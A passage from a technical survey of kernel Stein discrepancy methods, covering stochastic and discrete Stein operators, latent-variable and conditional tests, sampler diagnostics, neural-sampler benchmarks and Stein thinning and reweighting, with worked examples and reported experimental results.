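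The Stein kernel is linear in each of its two scores. If each point's score is estimated from its own independent batch, the kernel values for distinct points are therefore correct on average, and so is the U-statistic. The V-statistic is too high on average because it also multiplies each score by itself, and the squared noise does not average to zero.

For a posterior based on many independent observations, computing the score from a batch of 1 in 100 of them adds noise whose variance is, by a rough calculation, about 100 times the typical squared length of the full-data score. The noise in nU rises by about the same factor, so the test loses power and needs about 100 times as many sample points to detect a given error. The total number of gradients is then the same as with the full data. The method is most useful when the sample is already much larger than the test needs.

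### Avoiding repeated fits

When a user estimates the model's parameters from the data being tested, the bootstrap has to account for that. The 2025 composite test by Brück and colleagues refits the model for every bootstrap sample, which is slow if each fit requires an optimiser. Huang and Niu fit the model once, then correct each observation's function ξ_x using the model's *influence function*, which approximates how much that observation moved the fitted parameters. Each bootstrap replication only reweights the corrected n × n matrix, and the procedure never samples from the model.

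For a normal model with a constant kernel, ξ_x is the score, −(x − μ)/σ². An observation's influence on the fitted mean is x − μ, and the correction adds (x − μ)/σ², which cancels the score. They should cancel because the model's mean is estimated from the sample, so the two means cannot differ.

Across four simulation settings with 100 to 300 points and up to 30 dimensions, this test ran between 11 and 65 times faster than Brück and colleagues' test, usually with similar or higher power. In detecting mixtures of normal distributions, for example, it rejected 52 percent of the time at one signal strength, compared with at most 43 percent for the alternatives. But on a restricted Boltzmann machine with heavy-tailed noise, Brück and colleagues' test rejected 91 percent of the time and the faster one 78 percent. The faster test still needs all n² pairs and a usable estimate of the influence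 function. For the Boltzmann machine, Huang and Niu fixed the Gaussian length-scale at √60, the typical distance √(2d) in 30 dimensions.

| Method | Main cost | Guarantee | Power or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KSD | n scores, n² kernel values, B reweightings of the matrix | n^(−1/2) error; separation with a rich kernel | 1.0 (IMQ) and 0.02 (Gaussian) for the shift at d = 25 |
| Sliced KSD | n² one-dimensional kernel values per direction, plus the search | Zero only if Q = P, given the best directions | Nearly 1 as dimension rose; 0.96 on the Boltzmann machine |
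| Paired points | n scores, n/2 kernel values | Normal null distribution, no bootstrap | Generally much worse than the full test |
| FSSD | nJ | Almost surely separates, with an analytic kernel | Fell with dimension |
| Random Fourier features | nJ | Can be zero for a wrong distribution | Fell with dimension |
| Random feature Stein discrepancies | nJ | Depends on the features and how the user draws them | Fell with dimension for shape errors |
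| Nyström | mn + m³ | n^(−1/2) error if the weights cⱼ fall fast enough | Never exceeds the V-statistic |
| Stochastic scores | n batches of gradients, n² kernel values | U-statistic unbiased | Roughly 100 times the points for batches of 1 percent |
| Single-fit composite test | One fit, n² kernel values, B reweightings | Correct false-alarm rate for large n | Usually similar to or above repeated fitting, 11 to 65 times faster |

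## Discrete data, hidden variables and conditional models

Distributions over text, graphs and binary vectors have no gradient, so the Langevin operator does not apply. Other models have a gradient that is too hard to compute, because they contain hidden variables or because a program returns the density without its derivatives. The KSD still works in these cases if another operator produces functions with mean zero under the target.

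### Ratios instead of gradients

For discrete data, P assigns a probability p(x) to each state x. The ratio p(x′)/p(x) between neighbouring states takes over the role of the score, because the normalising constant appears in both probabilities and cancels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions via Stein Discrepancy*, arrange the values of each variable in a ring, so that every value has a next one and a previous one. For a single variable, their Stein operator is

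(T_P g)(x) = g(previous state) − (p(next state)/p(x)) g(x),

where g is any function on the states. Suppose that the ring consists of A, B and C, in that order, with unnormalised probabilities 1, 2 and 4.

| State x | Weight | p(next)/p(x) | (T_P g)(x) | Weight × (T_P g)(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | g(C) − 2g(A) | g(C) − 2g(A) |
| B | 2 | 2 | g(A) − 2g(B) | 2g(A) − 4g(B) |
| C | 4 | 1/4 | g(B) − g(C)/4 | 4g(B) − g(C) |

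The last column adds up to zero for every g, so the average under P is zero. The calculation never uses the total weight, 7.

In a sample that contains the three states in proportions a, b and c, the average of T_P g is g(A)(b − 2a) + g(B)(c − 2b) + g(C)(a − c/4). The simplest kernel equals 1 for identical states and 0 for different ones. It limits g to functions with g(A)² + g(B)² + g(C)² ≤ 1, which gives

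KSD = √((b − 2a)² + (c − 2b)² + (a − c/4)²).

Each bracket checks one of the ratios. A sample with equal numbers of each state has a KSD of 0.53. A sample with one A, two Bs and four Cs has a KSD of exactly zero. Finite samples cannot reach zero against the continuous targets discussed earlier.

With several variables, the operator sums one such expression per variable, changing that variable and holding the others fixed. Yang and colleagues prove that the KSD is zero only if Q = P, provided both distributions give every state a positive probability and the kernel is strictly positive definite on the states.

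The identical-or-not kernel meets that condition but is useless for large problems. A hundred binary variables have about 10³⁰ states, so a sample will almost never contain the same state twice, or even two neighbours. Yang and colleagues instead use exp(−h), where h is the fraction of variables in which the two states differ. According to *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*, discrete spaces often have no natural kernel. One natural candidate, the heat kernel, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, or about 10⁹⁰ operations for a hundred binary variables. For fitting models, that paper uses a discrete Fisher divergence, which needs no kernel and takes time proportional to n instead of n².

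### The discrete test on three models

Yang and colleagues compared their test with an MMD test that compared the n data points with n exact draws from the model. In each of 500 trials per setting, a coin flip decided whether the data came from the model or an altered version. Both tests used a 5 percent level and 5,000 bootstrap replications.

The first model was the Ising model of magnetism on a 10 × 10 grid, where each of 100 spins points up or down and tends to point the same way as its four neighbours. At temperature T, flipping a spin that matches all four neighbours multiplies the probability by exp(−8/T), which is 0.20 at T = 5. The researchers tested the model at T = 5 with 251 points and at T = 20 with 1,000, using data from nearby temperatures. The second model was a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and 25 hidden binary units, whose weights they perturbed with random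 noise. The third was a random-graph model for networks of 20 nodes, which have 190 possible edges. They used 100 networks and changed a parameter that controls how often two edges share a node.

Both tests had false-alarm rates of about 5 percent or less, and the KSD test missed fewer real differences in most settings. The exception was the random-graph model, where the MMD test was better at detecting a small increase in the parameter, from 0 to values below about 0.05. Yang and colleagues suspect that this change slightly alters the network's overall structure, while their operator compares networks that differ in one edge.

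The test also needs many observed networks, but a researcher studying a social network usually has only one, as *A Stein Goodness of fit Test for Exponential Random Graph Models* (2021) points out. That paper and *A Pure Hypothesis Test for Inhomogeneous Random Graph Models* (2025) build Stein tests for particular families of random graphs.

### What the choice of neighbours does

A more flexible construction lets the user choose which states count as neighbours. The Zanella operator, which Liu and colleagues describe in their monograph, is

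(T_P g)(x) = Σ κ(p(y)/p(x)) (g(y) − g(x)), summed over the neighbours y of x,

where κ is a function with κ(t) = t κ(1/t), such as t/(1 + t). It describes a particle that jumps from x to y at the rate κ(p(y)/p(x)). In the example above, the rate is 2/3 from A to B and 1/3 from B to A. Since B is twice as probable as A, equal amounts of probability flow each way under P, and the average is zero.

Neighbour relations must run both ways, and a chain of neighbours must connect every pair of states. If A and B were neighbours and C had none, the KSD would check only the ratio of A to B, and the proportion of Cs could be anything. A connection only through very improbable states is almost as bad as no connection, for the same reason that the Langevin operator fails on isolated modes. On a large grid, the Ising model has a mostly-up mode and a mostly-down mode below a temperature of about 2.27,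 and an operator that flips single spins is then barely sensitive to their proportions. Both temperatures in the 2018 experiments were above this value.

Discrete operators can compare distant modes directly, unlike the Langevin operator, because neighbouring states can be far apart. In the Ising model, each state could also have the state with every spin flipped as a neighbour, which would connect the two modes. But the user has to know which jump connects the modes, and few models have such an obvious symmetry.

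Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2022), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, measured how the choice of neighbours affects the test's power. Their states are sequences of varying length, and the neighbours of a sequence are made by inserting, deleting or replacing one symbol within its last J positions. The kernel counts the short runs of symbols that two sequences share. The table gives the fraction of samples each test rejected in four of their twelve scenarios.

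| How the data differ from the model | J = 1 | J = 5 | Edits anywhere | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk that sometimes pauses (8 long sequences) | 0.13 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Random walk that reverses instead of continuing (8 long sequences) | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Different transition probabilities (8 short sequences) | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Mean length 20 instead of 8 (30 sequences) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

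Editing only the end of a sequence ignores most of the evidence in it. Limiting which symbols could replace one another made no notable difference, so the location of the edits matters more than their number. Allowing fewer replacements also reduces computation, because the Stein kernel for one pair of sequences sums over every pair of their neighbours. With ten possible replacements at each of 20 positions, that sum has 40,000 terms.

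In the last row, the test did not detect that the real sequences were more than twice as long as the model's. The neighbours include longer and shorter sequences, so the operator can respond to length. The kernel is probably the cause, since Baum and colleagues normalised it to depend little on length. They recommend testing the lengths separately with a classical test. More generally, *Standardisation-function Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2021) observes that the choice of Stein operator can considerably affect a test's performance and that researchers had mostly ignored it.

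### Language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the exact, normalised probability of the whole text. Users can therefore compute the likelihood of real text, compare two models by likelihood, and draw as many samples as they like. The KSD's main advantage, that it does not need the normalising constant, is of little use for these models.

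The KSD still has a smaller advantage, because it uses the model's probabilities near each observed text, whereas the MMD uses only samples. In one experiment by Baum and colleagues, the model was a random walk on eight symbols, and the real process also paused in at most about one step in 32. With 30 sequences, the KSD test detected this more often than an MMD test with 100 model samples. It also beat a likelihood-ratio test that had to estimate the alternative from the data.

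If the user restricts the model to some of its outputs, such as questions, the normalising constant becomes unknown again, because it is then the total probability of every question the model could produce. Baum and colleagues tested this case with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The target was GPT-2's distribution over questions that begin with "How are" and end within five more tokens. The sample was 50 questions, some generated from the prompt "Where is" instead. The KSD tests detected the mixture more often than the MMD test. When few of the questions came from the second prompt, the KSD test that allowed insertions and deletions did better than the one that allowed only replacements.

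This is a real but very limited test on text. To keep the calculation manageable, Baum and colleagues edited only the last token before the question mark and considered 16 likely tokens there. They acknowledge that the neighbours may not connect all the questions. For example, "Where is my pigeon?" and "Where is the cat?" connect only through unnatural questions such as "Where is my?". Long texts would also need far more computation. Changing one token changes the probabilities of all the later ones, so trying 16 replacements at every position of a 1,000-token text takes 16,000 evaluations of the model for each text in the sample.

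### Hidden variables

Many models describe the data x through a hidden variable z, such as the topics of a document. The probability of x is then an integral, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, which often has no closed form, so even the unnormalised density is unavailable. Kanagawa, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models*, work around this by writing the score as an average. Differentiating under the integral and dividing by p(x) gives

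s_p(x) = ∫ ∇ log p(x|z) · [p(x|z) p(z)/p(x)] dz.

By Bayes' theorem, the factor in square brackets is the density of z given x. The score is therefore the average of ∇ log p(x|z) over hidden values z drawn from this density. For discrete data, the same formula holds with ratios in place of gradients.

For example, let z follow N(0, 1) and let x given z follow N(z, 1), so that x follows N(0, 2) and its score is −x/2. Given x = 3, z has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The conditional score is z − 3, and its average is −1.5, which equals −x/2. Averaging the conditional score over 500 independent draws of z given x = 3 estimates this value with a standard error of about 0.03.

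In realistic models, the draws of z come from a separate MCMC run for each data point. Random errors in the estimated scores average out in the U-statistic, as they do when each score uses only part of the data. But a chain that has not settled into its long-run distribution introduces a bias that does not average out. The theory requires this bias to shrink faster than 1/√n, so larger datasets need longer runs. Kanagawa and colleagues recommend discarding as many initial steps as the computing budget allows.

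### Which of two models fits better

With enough data, a goodness-of-fit test rejects any imperfect model, so Kanagawa and colleagues test which of two models, P₁ and P₂, is closer to the data. Their null hypothesis is that the KSD of P₁ is no larger than that of P₂. The statistic is √n (U₁ − U₂)/σ̂, where U₁ and U₂ are the U-statistics for the two models and σ̂ estimates the standard deviation of the scaled difference. If neither model equals the data distribution and the two differ, the statistic is approximately normal for large n. The test therefore needs no bootstrap and rejects at the 5 percent level when the statistic exceeds 1.645.

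One experiment used latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model in which each document mixes several topics and each topic has its own word frequencies. Each document had 50 words from a vocabulary of 100. The true model had three topics and a mixing parameter of 0.1, so most documents were mainly about one topic. The two candidate models had mixing parameters of 1.1 and 0.9, so the second was slightly closer to the true model. The researchers ran the sampler for 5,000 steps before collecting 500 draws for each document. The table shows the fraction of 300 trials in which each test correctly favoured the second model.

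| Documents | MMD test | KSD test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

When the first candidate was the closer one, the KSD test wrongly rejected it in less than 1 percent of trials. A second experiment used a Gaussian model with 50 observed and 10 hidden variables, for which the exact score is available. The test had almost the same power with estimated scores as with exact ones.

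When two models are nearly identical, the normal approximation can fail and cause false rejections. Kanagawa and colleagues suggest first using a two-sample test to check that the models differ.

A more basic concern is that each model has its own Stein kernel, so a smaller KSD need not mean a better model in the usual sense. Suppose the data follow N(0, 1). For a model N(0, σ²), the score difference is (1 − 1/σ²)x, so the KSD is proportional to |1 − 1/σ²|, which is 1.04 for σ = 0.7 and just under 1 for σ = 1,000. With enough data, the test would select a model that is a thousand times too wide over one that is 30 percent too narrow, although the likelihood is higher under the narrow model by a factor of about 500 per observation. The KSD penalises a wide model lightly because its score is almost zero everywhere. A user can guard against this by also comparing the spread of samples from each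 model with the spread of the data.

### Conditional models

A regression or a classifier models the output y given the input x, but not the distribution of x. Its density may also contain a normalising constant that depends on x. The KSD avoids both difficulties if the score is taken with respect to y only.

Matteucci and Kalinke (2026), in *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, construct the test from a kernel on the inputs and a Stein kernel on the outputs:

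k(x, x′) × k_p(y, y′), where k_p uses the score of y given x and the score of y′ given x′.

Averaging this product over pairs of observations gives the squared discrepancy. Under conditions on the kernels, it is zero only if the model is right for almost every input that the data distribution produces. Errors at inputs that never occur in the data have no effect.

The input kernel prevents errors at different inputs from cancelling. Suppose the model is y ~ N(x, 1), with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, but the true mean is 0.5 above the model's for positive x and 0.5 below it for negative x. If the input and output kernels are both constant, the discrepancy is the size of the average error, which is zero. If the input kernel is instead 1 + xx′, the discrepancy also includes the average of x times the error and rises to 0.25.

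According to Matteucci and Kalinke, Jitkrittum and colleagues introduced the conditional test in 2020 for real-valued vector outputs. Glaser and colleagues used it in 2023 to test whether models are well calibrated. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) develops tools for models that predict sequences, with protein design as a possible use. It advises users to consult domain experts because any single test result can be wrong.

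Matteucci and Kalinke (2026) extended the method to any outputs for which a suitable Stein operator exists. They tested it on pairs of angles, which describe the shape of a protein backbone, and on rankings of six items. In each case they compared the correct model with one whose outputs were too concentrated for every input, and with one that made this error only 20 percent of the time. The conditional KSD test and an MMD test had similar power against the constant error. The KSD test had more power against the occasional error, which the MMD test barely detected for rankings. The running times were similar. Some of the gap in power may come from the design of the MMD test, which splits the data in two and replaces the outputs in one half with draws from the model, so each side of the comparison has only n/2 points.

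### Targets without a usable gradient

Sometimes a program returns the unnormalised density p(x) but no gradient, or the gradient takes too long to compute. The gradient-free operator, which Han and Liu introduced in 2018, uses the score of a surrogate density π that the user chooses:

(T g)(x) = (π(x)/p(x)) (∇·g(x) + g(x)·∇ log π(x)).

Multiplying by p(x) cancels the p in the denominator and leaves ∇·(πg), whose integral is zero under the usual conditions. Setting π = p gives the Langevin operator. The unknown constant in p multiplies the KSD by a fixed factor, so users can still rank samples for one target or run a bootstrap test, but the size of the KSD has no meaning by itself.

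This operator offers another way to handle discrete data. In *Stein Variational Inference for Discrete Distributions*, Han, Ding and colleagues turn a discrete target into a density over continuous variables, which has no gradient at its jumps, and then apply the gradient-free KSD. They report better results than existing tests for intractable discrete distributions.

The weight π(x)/p(x) causes problems when the surrogate matches the target poorly. With the target N(0, 1), the IMQ kernel used earlier and a surrogate N(0, σ²) with σ² ≥ 2, the weight grows so quickly in the tails that the average squared KSD of exact draws from the target is infinite. Rare distant points then dominate the result.

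A surrogate in the wrong place can make a bad sample look excellent. If π is N(3, 1), the weight at x = −3 is about 10⁻⁶, so a sample of 100 copies of the point −3 has a KSD of 0.000008. Exact draws from the model score far worse, because those that land near 3 can have weights of 90 or more. Checking for a few dominant weights would not expose the bad sample, because its weights are all equal. But they are far smaller than the weights of draws from π, and this comparison shows that the sample lies where the surrogate has almost no mass.

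When the target has isolated modes, a wide surrogate can make the KSD more sensitive to a missing mode. Deleting the left half of the equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) gave an ordinary KSD of only 2p(0) = 0.009. With the gradient-free operator, whose weight includes the density itself, the value becomes 2π(0), which is 0.25 for the surrogate N(0, 10). But this surrogate has much wider tails than the target, so the average squared KSD of perfect draws is again infinite, and the larger signal is of little practical use.

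## Judging and improving the output of samplers

A sampler's draws can be poor because successive draws are too similar to carry much information, or because they follow the wrong distribution. Standard Markov chain diagnostics detect the first problem but not the second. The KSD is sensitive to both, so users can tune samplers with it. They can also choose points that make it small, although these points can be badly placed.

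### Why effective sample size misses bias

The unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) is a simple sampler with a known bias. It moves a point x to

x + (ε/2) s_p(x) + √ε Z,

where Z is fresh standard normal noise and ε is the step size. This approximates the Langevin diffusion, which leaves the target unchanged, but the approximation worsens as ε grows. For the target N(0,1) the draws settle on a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − ε/4) instead of 1, and neighbouring draws have correlation 1 − ε/2.

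Effective sample size (ESS) is the number of draws divided by 1 plus twice the sum of the autocorrelations at all positive lags. For ULA with this target, n steps have an ESS of nε/(4 − ε). The last column of the table is the KSD of ULA's long-run distribution, computed with the IMQ kernel used earlier (c = 1, β = −1/2).

| Step size ε | Variance of the draws | ESS of 1,000 steps | KSD in the long run |
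|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 26 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 143 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 333 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 0.26 |

At ε = 2 the draws are independent and the ESS is perfect, but their variance is twice what it should be. A plot of the chain over time would look ideal. Comparing the variances of several chains would not reveal the error, because every chain settles on the same wrong distribution. The ESS depends only on the correlations between draws. The KSD does depend on the target, and its value here, 0.26, is far above the 0.045 that 1,000 exact draws from the target typically give.

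A very small step is also a bad choice, because 1,000 steps at ε = 0.1 are equivalent to only 26 independent draws. The KSD of a finite run reflects both this sampling noise and the bias, so it tends to be lowest at an intermediate step size. Liu and colleagues tested this with ten runs of ULA on a Gaussian mixture, each 1,000 steps long. The errors in the estimated means and variances were smallest near ε = 0.01, and so was the KSD, which can be computed without knowing the true values.

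### Choosing a tolerance and a sampler

Gorham and Mackey applied the same idea to an approximate slice sampler. An exact slice sampler evaluates the likelihood of every observation for each new draw. The approximate version uses only some of the observations, and a tolerance determines how many. On a posterior with two modes, they ran 50 chains at each of several tolerances, with a budget of 148,000 likelihood evaluations per chain.

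The median ESS was highest at a tolerance of 0.1, the largest tested, and the median KSD was lowest at 0.01. The sample at 0.1 was far too spread out. With a tolerance of zero the sampler was exact but produced so few points that it barely covered the second mode. The sample at 0.01 looked most like the posterior, but this visual comparison is weaker evidence for choosing the tolerance by KSD than the measured errors in the ULA experiment.

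Their other study compared two samplers for a logistic regression with 51 coefficients, fitted to 10,000 images of handwritten sevens and nines. Both samplers use stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which estimates gradients from part of the data and skips the accept-or-reject step that would remove the bias. The full version, SGFS-f, inverts a 51 × 51 matrix for every draw. The faster version, SGFS-d, inverts only a diagonal matrix, which reduced the time per draw from 0.0019 to 0.0017 seconds.

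On 50,000 draws from each sampler, the KSD was clearly lower for SGFS-f. As an external check, Gorham and Mackey ran 100,000 steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower but trustworthy method, and compared its means and 95 percent ellipses for pairs of coefficients with those from each sampler. SGFS-f was closer here too, so the other sampler's time saving of about a tenth was not worth the loss of accuracy.

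The agreement is useful evidence because the flat prior puts this posterior outside their convergence guarantee. However, the 400-second KSD calculation mentioned earlier took about twice as long as SGFS-f needs, at its reported speed, to generate 100,000 draws, half of which are burn-in.

### What the benchmarks of neural samplers measure

A neural sampler is a network trained to turn random noise into draws from an unnormalised target. Many neural samplers also return the density q(x) of each draw, which makes other measures possible:

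- The evidence lower bound (ELBO) averages log p̃(x) − log q(x) over the network's own draws, where p̃ is the unnormalised target density. It never exceeds log Z.
- The evidence upper bound (EUBO) averages the same quantity over draws from the target. It is never below log Z.
- The ESS of the importance weights w = p̃(x)/q(x) is (Σw)²/(N Σw²) for N draws. It equals 100 percent when all the weights are equal. Despite its name, it is a different quantity from the ESS of a Markov chain, and it does depend on the target.

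These measures can disagree strongly about the same sampler. For example, the target could be an equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1). One sampler draws perfectly from the right-hand mode and never visits the left. Another visits both but puts 80 percent of its draws on the right. With unlimited draws, the measures have these values.

| Measure | Also requires | One mode missing | 80/20 instead of 50/50 |
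|---|---|---|---|
| KSD | Nothing beyond the score | Below 0.000005 | Below 0.000003 |
| ELBO, distance below log Z | q | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| ESS of the weights | q | 100% | 64% |
| EUBO, distance above log Z | q and target draws | 24.3 | 0.22 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 | Target draws | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Error in the mode weight | Location of the modes | 50 points | 30 points |

The KSD misses both errors, for the reasons given earlier. The ESS misses the absent mode because all the weights are equal in that case, but it detects the wrong proportions because it compares densities in different modes. The ELBO falls short of log Z for both errors, but the shortfall usually can't be calculated because Z is unknown. Even when Z is known, a shortfall of 0.69 could also come from small errors within the modes.

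*Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a benchmark whose protocol later papers follow, makes the same distinction. It recommends the EUBO because the ELBO and the ESS average over the model's own draws, which makes them less sensitive to missing modes. It also proposes entropic mode coverage, a heuristic score for how well the draws cover the known modes. *Stop the Sampler!* (2026), which uses this benchmark's code, and *No Trick, No Treat* (2025) both report the ELBO, EUBO and MMD. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (2025) uses the ELBO, MMD, entropic mode coverage and the Sinkhorn distance, an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. None of these lists includes the KSD.

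One likely reason is that the targets are artificial. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025), for example, uses a mixture of 40 Gaussians, a funnel-shaped density in 10 dimensions and a density with many wells in 32 dimensions. Researchers can sample such targets accurately, so they can use the MMD and the Wasserstein distance. They are also most concerned about missing modes, which the KSD detects poorly.

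Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié recommend measuring the error in the mode weights directly (*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, 2025). Their target is a mixture of two Gaussians with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and they increase the dimension and the distance between the modes until each sampler fails. For each setting, they compute 48 estimates of the larger weight, each from 8,192 draws.

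A standard Langevin sampler with an accept-or-reject step stayed in the mode where it started. Its estimates were always wrong but had zero variance, so agreement between runs was not evidence of accuracy. Sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of points through a series of intermediate distributions, recovered the mode weights until the dimension and the separation between modes were both large. A diffusion-based sampler called SLIPS did better, but the researchers had tuned every method with exact draws from the target, which a user would not have. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) uses the mode-weight error as its main measure.

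*A Practical Diffusion Path for Sampling* (2024) compares plain ULA with a version that follows a series of dilated targets. It reports the KSD alongside the MMD, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an approximate Wasserstein distance and a score for the number of points in each mode. The MMD and the KL divergence favoured the dilated version, which also covered the modes best visually. Other measures favoured plain ULA, and the paper suggests that these respond more to accuracy within modes than to coverage. The KSD should do the same when modes are far apart.

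*Multirate Stein Variational Gradient Descent for Efficient Bayesian Sampling* (2026) uses the KSD to measure how closely the samples match the target, on problems that include a 50-dimensional Gaussian and a Bayesian neural network. It uses a Gaussian kernel, with which the KSD can go to zero in three or more dimensions even when the samples do not converge to the target, so the moment errors and predictive scores it also reports are important. *Laplace-Fisher Gate Identities for Optimal Matrix-Gated Blended Score Estimation* (2026) defines the KSD among its measures, but its fixed-budget tables rely on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between one-dimensional projections, which it describes as stable in moderate dimension.

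### Boltzmann generators

A Boltzmann generator is a neural sampler for molecules. It targets the Boltzmann distribution, which is proportional to exp(−U(x)/k_BT), where U(x) is the potential energy of the configuration x, T is the temperature and k_B is the Boltzmann constant. The score is the force on the atoms divided by k_BT, so the KSD can be computed in principle, but recent papers use other measures.

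*FALCON* (2025) and *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) report the ESS of the weights and Wasserstein distances between generated and reference samples, including one for energies and one for the torsional angles that describe a molecule's shape. *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026) explains that the energy distance measures local accuracy, because a slight distortion can change the energy greatly, while the angle distance is sensitive to missing shapes. *Efficient Training of Boltzmann Generators Using Off-Policy Log-Dispersion Regularization* (2026) prefers the ESS to the energy distance, which compares only one number per configuration.

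*Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) found that a few draws with extremely small weights distort the ELBO, because it averages the logarithms of the weights and theirs are hugely negative. These draws barely affect the ESS, which uses the weights themselves. The paper cautions against using the ELBO for quantitative comparisons of such models.

Olsson, Noé and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Under the Streetlight*, criticise the field for comparing models against molecular simulations too short to contain the rare changes of shape that the models are meant to capture. They call the effective sample size (ESS) the one measure that needs no reference simulation, and they cite a model that did well on test likelihood and on a standard plot of molecular angles but had an ESS of about 3 percent. They also warn that a generator can have a high ESS even if it misses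 a whole stable state, so they recommend reporting the ESS together with a comparison of how often the molecule occupies each state.

Their recommendations do not include the KSD. It could be useful for emulators, generators that return no density and so have no ESS. But like the ESS, it would not detect missing states, and slightly distorted chemical bonds would probably dominate its value because they produce very large forces.

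### Choosing points to make the KSD small

A user can also improve a sample by searching for points or weights with a lower KSD. Several methods add one point at a time. Given the points x₁, …, x_{j−1} already chosen, they select the candidate x that minimises

k_p(x, x) + 2 Σ_{i<j} k_p(xᵢ, x).

With the IMQ kernel, the first term is ‖s_p(x)‖² + d, so it favours points with a small score. The sum favours points that offset the errors of earlier points. Gao and Arias-Castro show that three published methods share this rule and differ mainly in the candidates they consider.

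- *Stein Points* searches the whole space at every step with a numerical optimiser.
- *Stein Point MCMC* starts a short Markov chain at an earlier point and considers the states that it visits.
- *Stein thinning* considers only the n points of an existing sample. It keeps a running total for each, selects the smallest, and updates every total with one new kernel value. Choosing m points takes on the order of mn kernel evaluations, and the same point can appear more than once.

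Gao and Arias-Castro ran all three methods on an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), choosing 50 points each time. Stein Points reached a KSD of 0.105 after 4,821 evaluations of the density or score, while Stein Point MCMC reached 0.145 after 981.

The thinning example used a chain of 2,000 states that started far from both modes and then spent too much time on the right, with only 32 percent of its states in the left half-plane. Of the 50 points kept by thinning, 52 percent were in the left half-plane, and the KSD fell from 0.157 for the full chain to 0.098 for the thinned points. Fifty perfect draws would typically give a KSD of 0.27, and about 390 would be needed to reach 0.098. However, these modes overlap, so the score between them depends on their weights.

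Thinning has a guarantee, which Liu and colleagues state as

KSD(thinned)² ≤ KSD(best weights)² + (largest k_p(xᵢ, xᵢ)) × (1 + log m)/m.

The best weights here are the non-negative weights on the original sample that give the lowest KSD. The bound can be loose. The chain's starting point, (−8, −6), has k_p(x, x) ≈ 74, so with m = 50 the second term is at least 7 if the sample includes that point. The bound also guarantees the accuracy of n perfect draws only if m grows in proportion to n. Newer methods reach that accuracy with √n points, up to logarithmic factors.

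Reweighting, or Stein importance sampling, keeps every point but changes the weights. It finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k_p(xᵢ, xⱼ). For the earlier sample {1, 3} with target N(0,1), the best weights are 0.89 and 0.11, and they reduce the KSD from 1.85 to 1.37. Unlike ordinary importance sampling, it does not require knowing how the sampler produced the points, but solving for the weights takes time roughly proportional to n³.

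Gorham and Mackey tested reweighting on 100 draws from a standard normal in various dimensions, repeating the experiment 500 times. They measured the error of the estimated mean, which is a fairer test than the KSD, since the method minimises the KSD directly. The IMQ kernel gave better estimates than the Gaussian kernel.

Reweighting cannot recover the weights of isolated modes. If it puts total weight W on the left mode, the squared KSD is about W²A + (1 − W)²B, where A and B are the squared KSDs of the points in each mode against that mode alone. The minimum is at W = B/(A + B). With n₁ accurate draws on the left and n₂ on the right, and equal weights within each mode, A ≈ 2/n₁ and B ≈ 2/n₂, so

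W ≈ n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

This is the proportion the sampler produced, and the target's own weights do not appear in it. *General-purpose post-sampling reweighting method for multimodal target measures* (2026) addresses this problem differently, by estimating the density within each cluster of points and then reweighting whole clusters. It uses a test similar to that of Grenioux and colleagues.

Subset selection can undo early choices, which the greedy methods cannot. Chen, Clément and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection*, use the following procedure:

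1. Draw several random subsets of m points from a large pool of n, and choose one to start from.
2. Find the exchange of one point inside the subset for one outside that lowers the KSD most, and make it. Repeat until no exchange helps.
3. Replace a few points at random and return to step 2, then restart from new subsets and keep the best result.

With stored totals for each point, searching for one exchange takes time proportional to nm in a fixed dimension. The KSD used here has a Gaussian kernel whose length-scale is based on the median distance between the selected points, so the KSDs of two subsets may not be directly comparable.

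### Moving points downhill

KSD descent moves all the points at once. Liu and colleagues give the update, which Korba and colleagues derived in 2021:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − (ε/n²) Σⱼ ∇₂k_p(xⱼ, xᵢ),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the second argument. Because k_p already contains the score, the update requires second derivatives of log p.

Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) needs only the score:

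xᵢ ← xᵢ + (ε/n) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) s_p(xⱼ) + ∇_{xⱼ} k(xⱼ, xᵢ)].

The first term pulls points towards high density and the second pushes them apart. SVGD moves the points along the field in the kernel's space that lowers the KL divergence from the target fastest, and the KSD measures that rate. Liu and colleagues compare SVGD to minimising a function f, and KSD descent to minimising the length of its gradient. If f is convex, both methods lead to a minimum of f. If it isn't, the gradient can also be zero at maxima and saddle points, and KSD descent can stop there.

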